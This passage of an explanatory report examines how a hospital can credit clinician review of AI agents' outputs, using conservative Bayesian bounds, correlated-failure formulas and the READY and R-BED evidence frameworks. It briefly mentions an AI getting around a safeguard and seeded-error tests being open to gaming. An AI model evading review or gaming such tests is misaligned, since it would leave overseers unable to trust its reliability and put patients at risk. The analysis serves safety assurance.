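The hospital could instead give the range a probability distribution, but then it also has to defend the shape. Even a uniform distribution depends on the scale used to describe the range. A uniform distribution over success rates from 0.80 to 0.95 has a median of 0.875. The same range can be described as 5 to 20 audits per failure, and a uniform distribution over that scale has a median of 12.5 audits per failure, or a success rate of 0.92. For GPT-5.6-Luna, whose break-even rate is 0.890, the first distribution gives a 40% probability that clinicians are good enough and the second gives 73%, and the director said nothing that would favour either distribution.

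### The worst case or the average

With a distribution, the hospital can average over the director's beliefs instead of using the worst value in the range. There is a good argument for averaging when estimating how many audits will go wrong, because reliability is linear in a_h and the expected number of wrong audits therefore depends only on the average a_h. A hospital that always planned for the bottom of the range would waste money on corrections. Also, if five assumed quantities are all set to their least favourable values, the result may describe a combination that nobody believes in.

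An average can meet the target even when the deployment has a serious chance of missing it. Suppose an expert gives a 90% probability that clinicians succeed on 90% of routed cases and a 10% probability that they mostly defer to the agent and succeed on 50%. The average success rate is 0.86. With Sonnet 5's accepted-case rate at its estimate, the average reliability is 0.844, above the target of 0.76. But if the clinicians mostly defer, reliability is 0.737, so the expert's probabilities imply a 10% chance that the deployment misses its target. Averaging over 10,000 audits does not reduce this risk, because the same clinicians handle all of them.

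Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that experts struggle to state even one or two points on their belief distribution. Analysts then tend to choose a convenient formula for the rest of the distribution.

The worst case over a published range is the better choice for a certificate that other people will rely on, because anyone who accepts the range has to accept the result. Averaging suits internal planning by people who share the beliefs being averaged. If the range is so wide that the worst case is useless, the hospital needs data on that quantity and cannot get it by assuming a bell curve over the range.

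### From a bound to the next case

A lower bound on a_h concerns a long-run rate, but a doctor may want to know how likely it is that the next routed audit will end correctly. Suppose someone believes with probability 0.95 that a_h is at least 0.836, the 95% lower bound for 90 successes in 100. The worst distribution consistent with that belief puts 95% of the probability exactly at 0.836 and the other 5% at zero. The expected success rate is therefore at least

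0.95 × 0.836 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.794.

This expected rate equals the person's probability that the next case will succeed. Someone who was also certain that clinicians succeed at least half the time could replace the zero with 0.50 and get 0.819.

Bishop and colleagues treat the same problem for software that has to act on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. An expert believes with probability 1 − x that the software's failure rate per demand is at most y. If the expert says nothing else, the remaining probability x could all belong to software that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

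(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy.

Bishop and colleagues wanted a formal basis for a kind of reasoning they had met in practice, in which an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ treats it as certain that the rate is below 10⁻³. The formula does not justify this, because with x at 0.01 the bound is about 0.01, which is ten times too high. To support 10⁻³, the expert would need to be about 99.9% confident in 10⁻⁵. Making the software more reliable without reducing the doubt would hardly lower the bound, since almost all of it comes from the doubt. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" unless extensive failure-free operation supplements the initial beliefs.

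Doubt matters much less for the hospital, because its reviewers fail far more often than reactor software. The 5% doubt lowers the guaranteed success rate from 0.836 to 0.794 and Sonnet 5's reliability by 0.012. A 5% doubt would be enough to rule out a target of 99.9%.

Doubt of this kind affected the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was originally required to have a failure rate no worse than 10⁻⁴ per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the required reliability. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it. But according to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³,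 or how they dealt with their remaining doubt.

The 0.95 in the hospital's calculation must be a degree of belief, which a 95% confidence bound does not provide. The difference can be large. Suppose the clinicians succeed in 90 of 100 cases, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.836, and two experts each think the true success rate is either 0.80 or 0.90. The observed result is about 39 times as likely at 0.90. An expert who began with even odds should now be 97.5% sure that the rate is above the bound, while one who began 90% sure that the rate was 0.80 should be only 81% sure.

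### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference converts an expert's partial beliefs into a claim without requiring a full prior distribution. The expert states a few constraints, and a theorem gives the prior that satisfies them and leads to the weakest conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous vehicles and ask how many miles a vehicle must drive without a death to support a claim about its fatality rate.

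Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile in 2013. Suppose a company aimed to make its vehicle 100 times safer, and before any road testing an assessor is 90% sure that it succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver.

The least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the company's goal, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, since any better vehicle would be easier to tell apart from a bad one. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because a vehicle that barely misses the claim is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to expose. After n miles without a death, the assessor's belief in the claim is at least

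0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

This reaches 0.95 after about 69 million miles. Under the classical calculation, it takes 275 million miles before a vehicle with rate p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. If the assessor had been only 10% sure that the company met its goal, the conservative method would require 476 million. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but the assessor has to justify being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

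No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the worst expected fatality rate can be over-optimistic about the probability of meeting a target, and vice versa.

The method is harder to use for human review, where failures are routine. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that clinicians fail on at most 10% of routed audits and certain that they fail on at least 2%. The hospital then observes 10 failures in 100 audits. Under the theorem, the expert's guaranteed belief that the failure rate is at most 20% falls to about 3%. This is because the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two failure rates, 2% and just over 20%, and 10 failures in 100 fit the second much better. Raising the assumed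 minimum from 2% to 5% lifts the guaranteed belief to 95%. (These figures are calculated from the theorem and do not appear in the paper.) Because the result depends so heavily on a minimum that seemed harmless, the expert would have to justify it or add further constraints.

The same sensitivity appears in the vehicle study. To support a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths, classical testing requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the engineering goal has been met.

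Zhao and colleagues also consider how to assess a new version of the vehicle. Hospitals face the same problem whenever an agent is updated. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can count all of those miles towards it. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million miles is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong belief in the engineering goal applied to the old version, while the new version has only the weaker belief that it is no worse to support it.

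### How other safety fields credit people

Nuclear risk analysts usually describe the probability of human error with a lognormal distribution, specified by its median and an error factor. Multiplying the median by the factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing by the factor gives the 5th. Suppose clinicians' failure probability on routed audits has a median of 0.10 and an error factor of 3. The 5th and 95th percentiles are then 0.033 and 0.30. The mean is about 0.125, higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail, so an analyst who used the median as the expected failure rate would underestimate it.

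At the 95th percentile, a_h is 0.70. Combined with the 95% bound on accepted cases, this gives Sonnet 5 a reliability of 0.767, just above the target. However, the percentiles often rest largely on expert judgement. When they do, they are beliefs about an assumed quantity, even though they look like confidence limits.

Process-safety engineers more often limit the credit given to a human operator. In a chemical plant, an operator who responds to an alarm may be one of several layers of protection, and a common convention is to credit that response with reducing the risk by no more than a factor of ten without special justification. This amounts to assuming the operator fails at least one time in ten. The limit keeps a safety case from depending too heavily on one person, however good that person's record is.

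If a hospital adopted a similar cap and limited a_h to 0.90, it would need to use the lower of the cap and its confidence bound. A record of 200 correct reviews out of 200 would therefore count as 0.90, although its 97.5% lower bound is 0.982. The READY study's declared value is also 0.90, but it is set without evidence, whereas a cap only lowers a value that the evidence would otherwise support.

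### When people and AI fail on the same cases

Suppose an agent is wrong on 45% of routed cases and clinicians working alone are wrong on 10%. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that both fail on only 4.5%. But a record that confuses the agent may also confuse a clinician. In Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, the formula for two systems includes an extra term for this, from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

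P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities on a particular kind of case. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both.

Say half the routed cases are easy and half are hard. The agent fails on 20% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the clinicians on 2% and 18%. The averages are still 45% and 10%, but both fail on

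0.5 × (0.20 × 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.70 × 0.18) = 6.5%

of cases, nearly half as many again as the product suggests. Deference would raise the figure further, because clinicians who see a wrong answer may adopt it.

When the covariance is unknown, the probability that both safeguards fail can be anywhere within the Fréchet bounds, from max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) to the smaller of p_A and p_B. In the example, that range is 0 to 10%. Srivastava recommends these bounds for any pair of safeguards that haven't been shown to be independent.

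The deployment formula avoids the problem as long as a_h really is the success rate on routed cases, because a conditional probability already reflects any shared difficulty. The problem returns when the hospital takes a_h from a sample of all its audits. But the Fréchet bound can then rescue some of the data. If clinicians reviewing the agent's outputs fail on a fraction q of all audits, then at worst every one of those failures falls on a routed case, so

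a_h ≥ 1 − q / (1 − c).

For Sonnet 5 with q at 10%, a_h is at least 1 − 0.10/0.296 = 0.662, slightly below the break-even rate of 0.677. The policy would qualify if q were 9.5%. This calculation requires no assumption about which cases are harder, but the hospital would still have to use an upper confidence bound for q. For GLM-5.2, which routes 10.9% of cases, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.08, because a small routed group could contain nearly all the clinicians' failures.

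In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid estimating the covariance for one kind of system. One channel is conventional software that presumably contains faults. The other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails. If either channel can make the system safe, the system can fail only when the first channel fails and the second is imperfect. Perfection does not vary from one demand to the next, so the first channel's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this product is a conservative bound on the system's failure rate. With a first-channel failure rate of 10⁻³ and a 1% chance that the second channel is imperfect,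 the bound is 10⁻⁵.

Human review gets no credit under this argument because nobody could claim that a clinician might be perfect. The argument could apply to a short program that recalculates the creatinine ratio in a kidney-injury audit, if the program covered every way the audit could fail. It would not cover them all when the difficulty lies in the clinical notes.

The multiplication also treats the two probabilities as known. If an assessor is unsure of both, the doubts are usually correlated, since a careless developer would make both channels worse. Multiplying the assessor's average estimates then understates the risk. The reliability formula is less affected because, with c fixed, it adds the two success rates. Correlated doubts leave its average unchanged, although they make a very bad outcome more likely.

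### Crediting review only when it has been shown to work

READY lets an organisation declare a_h and qualify the policy on that condition. R-BED, the framework that Srivastava proposes in a preprint dated November 2026, would give the reviewers no credit until someone had tested them. It grades each safeguard on a ladder:

- **L0, present:** the safeguard exists and is on record.
- **L1, designed:** someone has reviewed its design, including whether the AI could get around it.
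- **L2, observed:** its measured effectiveness meets a threshold fixed in advance, judged by the conservative confidence bound.
- **L3, verified:** an independent party has verified that evidence.

A claim about a severe or irreversible harm can rely only on safeguards at L2 or above. For human review, this requires a seeded-error test at a realistic workload that also measures false alarms, deference to the AI and the speed of escalation. The reviewers must have the power to block or reverse the action. For the most serious claims, someone outside the team that runs the system must also test the reviewers.

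Each claim also receives a status. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds and a separate check that should block any refund over a limit. No excessive refund gets through in 25 forced attempts, but the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.137, above the 0.10 threshold, so the claim is "unresolved". After a retest with no failures in 60 attempts, the bound is 0.060 and the claim becomes "supported", but only for the tested version and conditions. The evidence record lists the components each result depends on. A major change to the model invalidates the results that depend critically on it, but not unrelated ones.

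Under these rules, Sonnet 5's declared rate of 0.90 would get no credit, since having a clinician in the workflow is at most L1 evidence. The hospital would still need a success rate for the routed cases. If it assumed that clinicians leave every output unchanged, reliability would be the agent's own accuracy, 282 correct in 375, with a 95% lower bound of about 0.71. That assumption could be wrong, because the inexperienced readers in the mammogram study did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. Counting every routed case as a failure would be safe without any assumption, and it gives 0.56.

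R-BED is stricter than READY about what counts as evidence, which is an advantage when a failure could be irreversible. READY's conditional claim is more useful before deployment, when the hospital has no reviewers to test but wants to know how good they would have to be. The hospital can combine the two approaches by using the break-even rate as the threshold for a later seeded-error test.

There is no evidence yet that R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava, its only author, acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor, and that seeded-error tests are costly and open to gaming. The preprint lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether independent testers find failures a system's own team misses and whether organisations can afford to keep the records.
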